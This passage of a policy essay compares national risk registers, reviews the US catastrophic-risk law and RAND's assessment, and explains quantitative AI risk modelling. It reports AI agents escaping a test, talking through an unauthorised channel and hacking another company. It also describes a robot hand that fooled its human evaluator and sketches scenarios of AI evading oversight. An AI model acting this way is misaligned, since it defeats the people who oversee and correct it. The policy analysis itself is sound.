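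The law could also discourage local experiments. According to China Policy's *Two Sessions*, Zhou Guangquan, a senior legislator, welcomes the law because it puts local and sector plans firmly under the national one and should curb arbitrary local deviations. Some of those deviations could be the experiments that Heilmann and Melton credit with keeping planning flexible. Central planners won't always know whether a city trying an unfashionable approach to AI is wasting money or is right.

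Officials can review a plan honestly and change its spending target every year without asking whether the underlying technology is still the best choice. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project had three stages, and its managers could have changed direction at the end of either of the first two. They kept the commitment to logic programming and specialised machines, and a follow-on project adapted the software to run on ordinary computers only after the ten-year project had ended.

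Planners could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on what would trigger a review, as Sarma and colleagues suggest for AI, if people whose jobs don't depend on the programme made the decision. For the Fifth Generation project, a simple test would have been whether its machines ran reasoning programs more cheaply than ordinary workstations. The machines would probably have failed this test by the end of the second stage, in 1989.

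## National risk registers and where they place AI

A national risk register ranks the dangers a country might face, and officials use it to decide which emergency plans to write, what to stockpile and what to rehearse. Britain has published one since 2008. It is a useful case because the government explains its method and has spent several years deciding where to place AI in it.

### How Britain makes its register

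The UK government's main risk assessment, the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified, but the public can read a shorter version, the National Risk Register. The *National Risk Register 2026* came out on 14 July 2026 and is mainly for emergency planners, businesses and voluntary groups.

Each risk has an owner, usually the department that would have to deal with it. The owner starts by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the danger, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, this is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. According to a Cabinet Office paper in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), once officials have agreed the scenario, the department fills in a spreadsheet of likelihoods and impacts, and specialist groups on subjects such as cyber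 attacks, natural hazards and human behaviour check that departments score consistently.

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition defines likelihood as the chance that a scenario will happen at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, but two years for malicious risks such as terrorism because attackers' plans change faster. For an attack, analysts weigh whether anyone intends to carry it out, whether they are able to, and how vulnerable the target is. They turn the result into a percentage so that attacks can go on the same chart as floods.

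Departments score impact under seven headings: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Each risk then gets one overall impact score and a place on a five-by-five matrix. The table shows the likelihood bands from the 2026 edition and the deaths and costs that the 2023 edition gave as examples for each impact score.

| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
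|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The top likelihood band starts at only 25% because everything on the list is fairly unlikely, but the labels can still be confusing. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives a future pandemic a "high" likelihood of 5–25%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (2026) reports the same band for a cyber attack on data centres, with the label "highly unlikely".

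The 2026 edition has 95 entries, seven of them new. The new risks include cyber attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems, a general digital failure like the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, and interference in the democratic process. The government removed disruption to Russian gas supplies from the register because Britain now relies on them much less. It also raised the impact rating of a major water supply failure to 5, after further analysis found much worse effects on essential services than officials had expected.

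Inclusion in the national register has practical consequences. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) describes the register as a planning tool that is not meant to predict events. Much of the planning is for consequences that many risks share, such as a loss of power. England's 38 Local Resilience Forums, which bring together the emergency services, councils and health providers, write registers for their own areas. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires local emergency bodies to assess the risks in their area, but the national register rests on government policy.

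### What a five-by-five matrix leaves out

Two risks can share a cell, both scoring 3 for likelihood and 3 for impact, even when the expected loss from one is fifty times that from the other. A 1% chance of losing £100 million has an expected loss of £1 million, while a 5% chance of losing £1 billion has an expected loss of £50 million. They can score the same because the likelihood band spans a factor of five and the cost band a factor of ten.

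A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. A 4.9% chance of losing £900 million has an expected loss of about £44 million and scores 3 for likelihood. A 5.1% chance of losing £110 million has an expected loss of under £6 million but scores 4, so it looks more pressing.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than one in ten. Matrices do worst when rarer dangers are also more damaging, and may then rank risks less accurately than chance. That pattern is common in national registers, where pandemics and nuclear accidents are much rarer than storms.

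The two assessment periods add another distortion. A cyber attack with a 12% chance of happening within two years scores 4. If the danger stayed constant, the chance over five years, the period used for floods, would be about 27%, and the attack would score 5. Someone comparing cyber attacks with floods on the chart could easily miss this.

In *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (2015), the safety researcher Nijs Jan Duijm accepted many of these criticisms but argued that better design could address several of them. Duijm preferred a chart with continuous scales, which lets planners place each risk at its estimated value instead of rounding it into a box. The Cabinet Office already moves partly in this direction by adding lines to its charts for individual risks to show how uncertain the scores are, and its assessors rate their confidence in each score.

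Officials could also reply that they never meant to rank risks by expected loss. Kaplan and Garrick thought that multiplying probability by damage was misleading. The defence is fair if planners use the matrix only to check that they have not overlooked a serious danger. It is much weaker if a finance ministry uses the scores to divide money between flood barriers and vaccines.

Duijm's improvements would not help with the top level of the impact scale, which has no upper limit. A disaster that kills 1,500 people and one that kills 500,000 both score 5. Officials could fix this by adding a sixth and a seventh level. Without them, the worst outcomes people fear from AI would, if included in a register, get the same score as a major failure of the water supply.

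### The register and Covid-19

Before 2020, British registers ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest risks. The 2017 edition described a flu pandemic in which up to half the population fell ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people died. A separate entry covered emerging infectious diseases, such as SARS, with a worst case of several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. By the end of 2022, Covid-19 had killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

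The total was well within the range for influenza, so anyone who read the flu entry as "a very bad respiratory pandemic" had a reasonable idea of the scale. But officials planned specifically for influenza. They stockpiled antiviral flu drugs and assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading. Their draft law for a flu pandemic was useful as the starting point for the Coronavirus Act, but Britain had no plan for large-scale testing and contact tracing, or for a lockdown.

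The Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report, on preparedness, in July 2024. Its chair, Heather Hallett, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The Inquiry found that risk assessment had relied too much on one scenario and its likelihood. Planners had focused on coping with the disease's effects instead of preventing its spread. They had also paid too little attention to how one emergency sets off others, and to long-term weaknesses such as poor health among some groups. Risk assessment was also poorly connected to the strategy for dealing with the risks.

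Nobody could have been expected to predict Covid-19 itself, but SARS in 2003 and MERS from 2012 had already shown that coronaviruses could cause deadly outbreaks. In 2016 British health officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak, which raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing that the government did little to answer. A better risk register would have helped, but officials already had a warning without one.

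The Inquiry recommended using a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk instead of relying on a single reasonable worst-case scenario. It also recommended that assessments cover prevention, long-term risks, the effects on vulnerable people and the country's actual capacity to respond.

Six years after Covid-19 arrived, the UK government has changed part of its method. The pandemic entry now covers "disease X", an unknown pathogen. It assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms, the same share as in the 2017 flu scenario, though the government warns that more or fewer people could fall ill. A disease that spreads before people feel ill requires different measures from one that spreads only afterwards, and a single figure doesn't capture that difference. The 2026 edition does contain eight linked scenarios, in which one risk has several versions, such as coastal, river and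 surface-water flooding.

### The Dutch and Canadian methods

In the Netherlands, a network of research institutes does the national risk analysis for the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security, part of the justice ministry. The public health institute, RIVM, coordinates the network, whose members include the applied research organisation TNO and Clingendael, which studies international relations.

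The analysts write scenarios for themes such as natural disasters, cyber threats and social polarisation, often several for the same danger. They score each scenario's likelihood over five years and its impact on criteria drawn from the country's vital interests, including deaths, costs, disruption to daily life and damage to democratic institutions. They weight the criteria to combine the impacts, then change the weights to check whether the ranking changes. Readers can then see whether a risk ranks high under most views of what matters or only under one.

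This method has two advantages over the British one. Its weights are explicit, so people can argue about them, and its scorers have less at stake. A British department scores the risks it would be blamed for mishandling, so it might underrate a danger it has neglected or overrate one to win funding. The British expert groups are there partly to catch this, but they review a score the department has already chosen.

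Assessing several variants of a risk does not guarantee that they include the danger that matters. Earlier Dutch assessments included a mild and a severe flu pandemic, which differed in the number of deaths but involved the same kind of virus. It would have been more useful to vary features that change the response, such as whether people can spread the disease without symptoms. Dutch analysts also depend on the ministry that commissions their work, which limits their independence.

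Canada has tried to assess slow-moving dangers in the same exercise as immediate ones. Participants vote on how severe each hazard would be within the next five years. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* also includes a "future lens" showing how they expect the level of risk to change over 30 years. British officials assess immediate and long-term dangers in separate documents, using different methods, and AI appears mostly in the long-term one.

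### Where AI appears in the British documents

AI entered the UK's National Risk Register in August 2023. It was described briefly among the examples of chronic risks, which are dangers that build up over years, and was given no score. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) quotes the Labour MP Darren Jones, then in opposition, complaining that the government had "barely mentioned" AI in the register and that ministers did not know what to do. In July 2026 Jones, by then a senior minister, presented the new edition to parliament, and it still listed AI as a chronic risk.

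The UK government had meanwhile covered chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025). It groups 26 risks, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and fraud, into seven themes. GO-Science developed the method with the Cabinet Office, and they argued that the usual probability-based approach works less well for chronic risks because they are systemic and long-lasting. The team instead collected evidence, held futures workshops and mapped how the risks affect each other. It did not place any of the risks on a matrix. The government has not published its assessment of one risk, end-to-end encryption, which is still under review.

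The four pages on AI cover bias, privacy, deepfakes, fraud, job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. Officials also warn that AI could help people design biological weapons and carry out more sophisticated cyber attacks. They list unemployment and an arms race between countries as longer-term uncertainties. They mention that AI could outpace safety measures, but they do not name loss of control. Their examples of what AI can do, such as passing exams and making images from text prompts, were already dated in July 2025. The government intends to publish a new analysis before the end of the current parliament, which could last until 2029.

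The science department has a third document, the AI risk register, which it set up in 2023. Feryal Clark (2024), a minister in the department, told parliament that a unit called the Central AI Risk Function keeps the register and brings together policymakers and AI experts. The register gives each AI risk a likelihood and an impact (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024). One part of government thus scores AI risks the way floods are scored, while another thinks such scoring suits AI poorly. Both could be right, because a deepfake fraud is much easier to score than a gradual change in who holds power.

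Outsiders can't check how well the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology does this. The department said in early 2024 that it would start publishing the register that spring, but it does not appear to have done so. When an MP asked how many risks were on the register, the department gave no number. Another MP asked whether officials had a deadline for acting on a risk after adding it. The minister Saqib Bhatti (2024) replied that the right plan depended on the risk, which suggests that there was no general deadline. The government has since reorganised its departments, so a different one may now be in charge of the register.

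Loss of control is on this unpublished list. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include it. Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not say whether it would. His written parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, said that the existing register treated AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's AI register included loss-of-control scenarios. The same day, an MP asked the science department how it defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. Kanishka Narayan (2026), a minister there, described research on the subject but gave no definition. Without one, two departments could both say they are preparing for loss of control while preparing for different things.

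None of the new risks that the UK government described in the July edition involves AI systems escaping human direction, and the government still lists "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" among the chronic risks. It told risk owners to set out how chronic risks, including AI, affect acute ones. The owner of a cyber-attack entry, for example, has to consider that AI makes attacks faster and easier to launch. This is a sensible way to deal with AI as a tool for people who intend harm, but it doesn't cover incidents in which nobody intends harm.

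Much of the thinking about chronic risks is also private, which is a further problem. In April 2026 Siân Berry (2026), a Green MP, asked the government to show parliament its analysis of how to manage the technology risks on the chronic list. She accepted that some of it had to stay secret, but argued that not all of it did.

### Whether loss of control is acute or chronic

The government defines an acute risk as a discrete event that needs an emergency response, and a chronic risk as a continuous challenge that gradually wears away the economy, security or way of life. Loss of control could fit either description. If a benefits agency let AI make more of its decisions every year until nobody on the staff could take the work back, that would be a chronic risk, because no single day would count as an emergency. But officials would need an emergency plan for an acute event, such as AI agents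 breaking out of a company's test system and disrupting payments across the country within two days.

A small incident of the second kind has already happened. In July, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test, communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In this letter, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan, by then minister for AI, what the incident meant for Britain's AI safety rules and whether companies had to report such events.

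Three months later, the government was describing loss of control in terms that sound like an acute risk. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) defined it as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight, and warned that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and more widely than those governments are set up to handle. Britain's cyber-security agency and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI, were working out how to respond. The government was also looking at ways to report near misses.

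Climate change is a useful precedent. It is a chronic risk, but the heatwaves and floods it worsens are acute risks with their own scores and plans. The government could likewise keep gradual dependence on AI among the chronic risks and add an emergency entry for AI agents that act outside human control.

Existing plans would cover the consequences of an incident involving rogue AI agents, which is one argument against planning for it separately. If the agents caused a power cut, hospitals would need generators just as they would after a storm. But someone would also have to stop the agents. A plan would need to specify who can order a data centre to disconnect customers, what happens if the computers are abroad, and how officials would communicate if they could not trust their own networks. Storm plans do not cover these questions, which would be hard to settle in two days.

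Scoring is a more serious difficulty. A House of Lords Library briefing described the pathways to loss of control as theoretical and their likelihood and impact as uncertain. Disease X is uncertain too, but the government gives it a likelihood and can point to several pandemics in the past century. The Hugging Face incident shows that the first steps of a pathway can happen, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would lead to disaster.

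The method for malicious risks may be a better starting point for AI than the one for accidents. It combines the attacker's intent and capability with the target's vulnerability, and it works for attacks that have never happened. Analysts can estimate how often an AI system tries to get round restrictions without assuming that it has intentions in the human sense. Narayan told parliament that researchers at the AI Security Institute already study both the capabilities that could help AI evade human control and models' tendency to act against their developers' aims. The two-year period for malicious risks would also suit AI better, since a five-year estimate made in 2026 has to cover systems that nobody has designed yet.

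Choosing the scenario would still be contentious. Officials are supposed to leave out highly unlikely extremes, and specialists disagree about whether an AI takeover is one of them. A cautious drafter might choose a week of disrupted services, while an alarmed one might choose the permanent loss of control over critical infrastructure. Either could become the only version that everybody prepares for, as influenza did. Two or three variants would be safer, provided each called for a different government response. For example, the developer could still be able to switch the system off in one, while copies could be running on computers abroad in another. In a third, officials could be unable to tell whether an AI system or a hostile state was responsible.

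By late November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was discussing the danger in public. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* (2026) reports that he read MPs part of a letter from the AI Security Institute. Its experts believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee to oversee the government's work on AI, three years after Jones had called for a similar body. The committee could ask for an emergency entry on loss of control before the next full edition of the register, since the UK government (2026) says it updates its risk assessments as threats change.

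## The US law on assessing global catastrophic risk

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which ordered an assessment devoted to the very worst disasters. Britain's risk register has no separate level for these. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, had introduced the act that summer. It became law as part of the annual defence bill, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

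### What the law requires

The act is now part of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, which covers domestic security. It defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would cause human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress set no threshold for deaths or economic damage. The act's examples of threats include "emerging technologies" without naming AI, but the Department of Homeland Security chose AI as one of six subjects to assess.

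The secretary of homeland security, working with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), had a year to submit the first report to four congressional committees and must report again every ten years. Each report must give expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. The law requires such figures for individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible". The secretary must also forecast, in words and numbers, whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years.

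The act requires the secretary to involve officials including the national security adviser and senior people from the Pentagon, the FBI, NASA and the health and energy departments. It gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the work, so the secretary cannot use it to make the Pentagon share its view of nuclear war.

The original bill was stronger. *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022) describes a version that made the president responsible and created a committee of agencies, co-chaired by a representative of the president. The committee included the director of national intelligence, who now leads the president's AI task force but is not on the final list.

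The secretary must also add a strategy for meeting people's basic needs in a catastrophe to each federal operational plan for emergencies. The planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy or too damaged to help. FEMA must then test the strategy in a national exercise, and the secretary must report the results to Congress.

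### Which duties the government has met

| Duty | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 23 December 2023 | Published in October 2024 |
| Response strategy | None | No public sign of one |
| Exercise to test the strategy | One year after the strategy | No public sign of one |
| Report on the exercise | One year after the exercise | Depends on the exercise |
| Second assessment | December 2033 | Not yet due |

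The assessment was about ten months late. RAND announced it in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), on 31 October. For the other duties, each deadline depends on the step before, and Congress set no date for the first step. The exercise therefore has no deadline unless the secretary writes the strategy.

The strategy may exist without the public knowing. The Senate committee's version would have required the government to publish it, but the final act does not.

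The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* explains that FEMA runs large exercises under a 2006 law that Congress passed after Hurricane Katrina. According to Legis1, a site that covers Congress, the current exercise began in April 2026 and will end in 2027. It deals with the damage after terrorists help to carry out cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. This is close to what the 2022 act describes, but Colorado's state government is taking part as a working partner, whereas planners under the act must assume that states can barely function. FEMA does not publish the results of these exercises, so outsiders will not learn much from this one.

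### How RAND assessed six hazards

The department gave the assessment to a research centre that RAND runs for it. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) searched databases for unclassified research on each hazard and summarised it. They asked the same questions about all six, including the risk's causes, its potential harm, the quality of the evidence and possible ways to reduce the danger. They considered ecological damage, social breakdown and lost human capabilities as well as deaths, because an event that killed relatively few people could still bring organised society to a halt.

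| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | About 30 m wide: every 100 years; 300 m: every 100,000 years; 3 km: every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomy | Constant or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | Every 15,000 years | Incomplete geological record | Constant |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker later | Rising |
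| Pandemics | No overall figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood | Rising |
| AI | No figure | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Rising |

The entry for AI in the last column is less certain than it looks. One of RAND's tables marks the risk as increasing, but the text beside it says that the uncertainties make it hard to determine the change "with any confidence". Willis and colleagues expect the total risk from all six hazards to rise. They can conclude this without exact figures because the risk from three of the other hazards is rising and none is clearly getting much smaller. But Congress also asked for a total over 30 years, which Willis and colleagues leave out of their list of tasks.

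They give two reasons for not building the assessment around probabilities. First, evidence is thin for several of the hazards, and they doubt that structured interviews with experts would help much when a risk is very new or poorly understood. Second, they think that ranking such different hazards by a single number would hide more than it showed. Instead, they describe how each catastrophe could unfold, which lets planners see where they could intervene and which steps nobody understands. By contrast, *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, collects experts' likelihood estimates wherever they exist.

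### What a long record provides

RAND's figures for two of the hazards are enough to estimate the risk over the 30 years that Congress chose. If an event happens at random about once every *T* years, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − e^(−30/T). That chance is roughly 26% for an asteroid that could destroy a city, 0.03% for one that could devastate a country and 0.0003% for one that could devastate the world. It is 0.2% for a supereruption, which throws out at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material.

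These numbers are uncertain. Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, mostly from the past 50 million years. Simple division gives about one every million years, some 70 times rarer than RAND's figure. Erosion and burial destroy the evidence of old eruptions, so the count is a minimum, and any estimate depends heavily on how researchers allow for the missing eruptions.

The frequency of supereruptions also doesn't measure the damage one would cause. The latest, at Taupō in New Zealand, was 26,000 years ago, long before anyone depended on global grain markets. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, geological evidence is much more useful for estimating the probability of a supereruption than its consequences.

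The historical record is less useful for hazards that depend on human decisions. A planner cannot tell from the number of past wars whether two governments will fight next year, which is why published estimates for nuclear war vary so widely. AI has no comparable history of disasters.

### What the AI chapter concludes

Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. A malicious person could use it to plan an attack, or a badly designed system could make harmful decisions in a power grid or a military headquarters. They consider AI more likely to lead to nuclear war by wrongly reporting an incoming attack, after which a leader orders retaliation, than by launching weapons itself, which is the least likely of their cases.

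The chapter has good evidence that AI systems can fail or be misused. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a robot hand whenever a human observer thought it had grabbed a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grab to the observer. In another, chemists changed a drug-discovery system to favour toxic molecules, and it produced candidates for chemical weapons. But the evidence does not come close to showing a catastrophe. Someone would still have to make the chemicals, which takes skill and equipment.

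They conclude that the evidence is inadequate to determine whether AI would add enough to existing dangers to cause a global catastrophe within 30 years. They call the likelihood of AI taking control from humanity over a century unknowable, and find "no compelling evidence" that it could happen in the next 30 years.

Their support for the 30-year claim is thin. The footnote cites an article about AI consciousness and a paper arguing that sudden jumps in language models' abilities may be an illusion created by how researchers measure them. Neither settles the question, because a system could escape human control without being conscious, and steady progress could still lead to very capable systems.

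Readers could also easily mistake the conclusion for a low probability. Willis and colleagues warn elsewhere that low confidence in an outcome doesn't make it unlikely, and they call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain". They are reporting a lack of evidence, so a minister would be misusing the chapter by quoting it to show that AI takeover is improbable before the 2050s.

The chapter reports estimates made by others. In surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022, the median answer was a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The figure in a similar 2019 survey was 2%. In another study, 80 participants, 32 of them with expertise in AI, estimated a 5% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. This is about 25 times the figure for a supereruption over 30 years. Because the AI figure is based on opinion and the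 supereruption figure is a geological estimate, the comparison can't show that AI is 25 times more dangerous. It does show how much a total risk estimate for Congress would depend on whether analysts accepted expert opinion.

The chapter is weakest on emergency planning. RAND's team decided that planning for response and recovery was "not applicable" to AI because nobody knows how a catastrophe would happen. But the act calls for a strategy that works when the power, water and telephones have failed, whatever the cause. Officials can store food for such a failure without first agreeing on how AI might cause it.

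Researchers have since tried to fill in the missing pathways. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) identifies the same lack of step-by-step accounts and proposes a way to map the pathways. Later, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND tried to describe how AI could cause human extinction. The scientist wrote in Scientific American that they had doubted whether forecasts of this risk, which often range from 0 to 10% for this century, were much use to policymakers.

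### How AI interacts with other risks

In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), founded in 1945 by scientists from the atomic bomb project, published *Converging Risks*, a longer study of AI's effects on other dangers. It draws on workshops with over 300 people about biological weapons, cyber attacks, nuclear war and military uses of AI. The Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, funded the work and helped to organise the workshops. FAS says the study's views are its authors' own.

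FAS uses the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, which is common in national security. Threat covers who might cause harm and what they can do, vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence is the resulting damage. AI could raise all three. In a cyber attack, it could help a criminal group find a way into a power company, write messages that deceive the company's staff, and spread the disruption before engineers could react. Hypothetically, if AI doubled the threat and raised vulnerability and consequence by half each, the risk would be 4.5 times as high.

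FAS does not put numbers into the formula, and multiplying the factors would be misleading if they affected each other. The clearest case is loss of control, where poor supervision of a powerful AI system is a vulnerability that creates the threat if the system escapes. FAS accepts that threat and vulnerability are hard to separate here. The formula is better as a checklist, since officials who worry about attackers can use it to remember to look at their own systems too.

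The FAS report treats disagreement about AI differently from RAND's chapter. It describes three views: that current AI is overhyped, that it is a powerful but normal technology, and that it may lead to autonomous systems beyond human control. The report examines global risks mostly through the second and third views, because they make such risks easiest to see. That focus is reasonable for a report about global risk, but it gives readers who hold the first view little to test that view against.

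FAS also recommends preparing for failure, through public health plans, stronger cyber defences and ways to communicate in a crisis. RAND's chapter left this part of the response to AI blank.

### Whether ten years is too long

The second assessment is due in December 2033. Supervolcanoes will be about as dangerous then as they were in 2024, but the first assessment's AI chapter is already out of date. Its examples include a lawyer who submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented, and users who typed special prompts to make a chatbot swear. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company.

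In *Global Existential Risks*, Pielke (2024) praised the report but recommended a new assessment every year or two and wanted Congress to add more hazards. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has long criticised exaggerated claims about climate change, particularly welcomed the report's finding that climate change is not an existential risk, so his praise partly reflects a view he already held. The case for more hazards is strong, since the act asks for a comprehensive list of threats. RAND's team did not assess severe solar storms, for example, even though it used them to illustrate how to manage a risk and suggested stockpiling electrical transformers.

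Pielke also credited the report's quality to RAND's distance from political appointees. That distance protects what the researchers write but does less to ensure an update, because the homeland security secretary, a political appointee, decides when to commission one.

The secretary could order a new assessment at any time, because ten years is the longest gap the law allows. RAND has already published more work on the subject. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports an online Delphi study with 24 American specialists on which laws and policies would best reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. The study came out 17 months after the first assessment but does not replace it, because the study is about remedies and no official has to respond to it.

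Repeating the full assessment every year would waste effort on volcanoes and could turn the AI chapter into a routine update that nobody reads. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a short briefing for policymakers, offers a better basis for timing. Like Sarma and colleagues, FAS wants governments to agree in advance which changes in AI should prompt a decision. Its indicators include how quickly AI spreads and how much AI systems contribute to AI research. Congress could keep the ten-year report and add a duty to reassess AI within, say, 90 days of an indicator passing an agreed level. Someone other than the secretary would have to measure the indicators, or this deadline could slip as easily as the one for the exercise.

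## How a quantitative model of an AI risk is built

Willis and colleagues gave no figure for an AI catastrophe, partly because there was little evidence to base one on. Nuclear engineers had a similar problem in the early 1970s. Reactor disasters were too rare to provide statistics, but pumps and valves failed often enough for engineers to know how reliable they were. They therefore used probabilistic risk assessment, which computes the chance of an accident from the chances of the events leading to it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study was the first large-scale use of two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees, to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system.

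### Fault trees and event trees

To build a fault tree, engineers put an accident at the top, list what could cause it, then list what could cause each of those things, and stop when they reach failures they have data for. An AND gate means everything below it has to happen, and an OR gate means any one thing is enough.

Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps that share a power supply, and either pump can do the job alone. Cooling fails if the power fails OR if pump A AND pump B fail. If each pump independently fails one time in 100, both fail together one time in 10,000. If the power supply fails one time in 1,000, the whole system fails about 11 times in 10,000. Ten of those eleven failures come from the power supply, so adding a second power supply would help far more than adding a third pump.

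An event tree starts with a first failure and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. For example, a cooling pipe might break once in every 1,000 years of operation. If emergency cooling then fails, the containment building might still hold the radiation nine times out of ten.

| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling works | 0.001 × 0.9989 | 0.000999 |
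| Cooling fails, containment holds | 0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.9 | 0.00000099 |
| Cooling fails, containment fails | 0.001 × 0.0011 × 0.1 | 0.00000011 |

The worst outcome happens about once in nine million years of operation. The 0.0011 in the table comes from the fault tree, and engineers routinely join the two diagrams this way. Adding an estimate of damage to each row makes it one of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets of pathway, probability and damage.

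### Why AI systems don't fit the nuclear method

Nuclear engineers can model a reactor by dividing it into parts with known failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that a modern AI system can't be divided this way. Developers also keep retraining it, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. The paper compares the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it was running.

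The adapted method starts with a catalogue of the AI system's features: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the tools and access it has, and the areas of society it could affect. Assessors trace each feature forwards to the harms it could contribute to, and work backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible. They consider the system's weaknesses as well as its skills, because an AI system can also cause harm by doing something badly.

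Assessors then put each risk into a band for likelihood and a band for severity, write down their assumptions, and enter everything in a workbook that produces a report card. The bands are deliberately coarse, often spanning a factor of ten, because the evidence is too weak to support exact probabilities. This lets assessors cover many kinds of hazard with a manageable amount of work. But as with Britain's risk matrix, a risk can grow a great deal without leaving its band.

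### Taking an attack apart

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, divides the attack into stages rather than analysing the parts of the AI system. A criminal who breaks into a company has to get through several stages, any of which can go wrong, and AI changes the odds at each one. The method has six steps. Modellers choose the risk pathways, split each into parts, estimate the risk without AI, pick indicators of what an AI system can do, estimate how much AI raises each part of the risk, and combine the results by simulation.

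Modellers choose pathways by asking who attacks, what they attack and how. For cyber attacks, combining existing lists of actors, targets and methods gives 560 possibilities. Murray and colleagues remove the unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists sabotaging a power grid, and favour attacks that have often happened and that AI would probably make easier.

Every misuse pathway then has the same four factors:

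expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Modellers separate the first two factors because AI could draw in new criminals or help existing ones work faster, which call for different police responses. The chance of success takes the most work to estimate. For cyber attacks, the modellers divide it using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting in, moving between machines and stealing data. Specialists estimate the chance that each tactic works if the previous one did. The modellers then multiply these chances together, as with the AND gate earlier, because the attack succeeds only if every tactic works.

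Modellers must judge how finely to divide an attack. Narrow stages are easier to estimate and to match to tests of AI skill. But two specialists estimating the same narrow stage may imagine different attacks, and their combined figures may then describe an attack that none of them had in mind. A specialist who judges a broader stage as a whole also allows for tricks that a detailed list of steps would miss. Murray and colleagues keep dividing until they think a specialist could estimate each piece, but stop earlier if good data exists for the whole stage.

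### A baseline without AI

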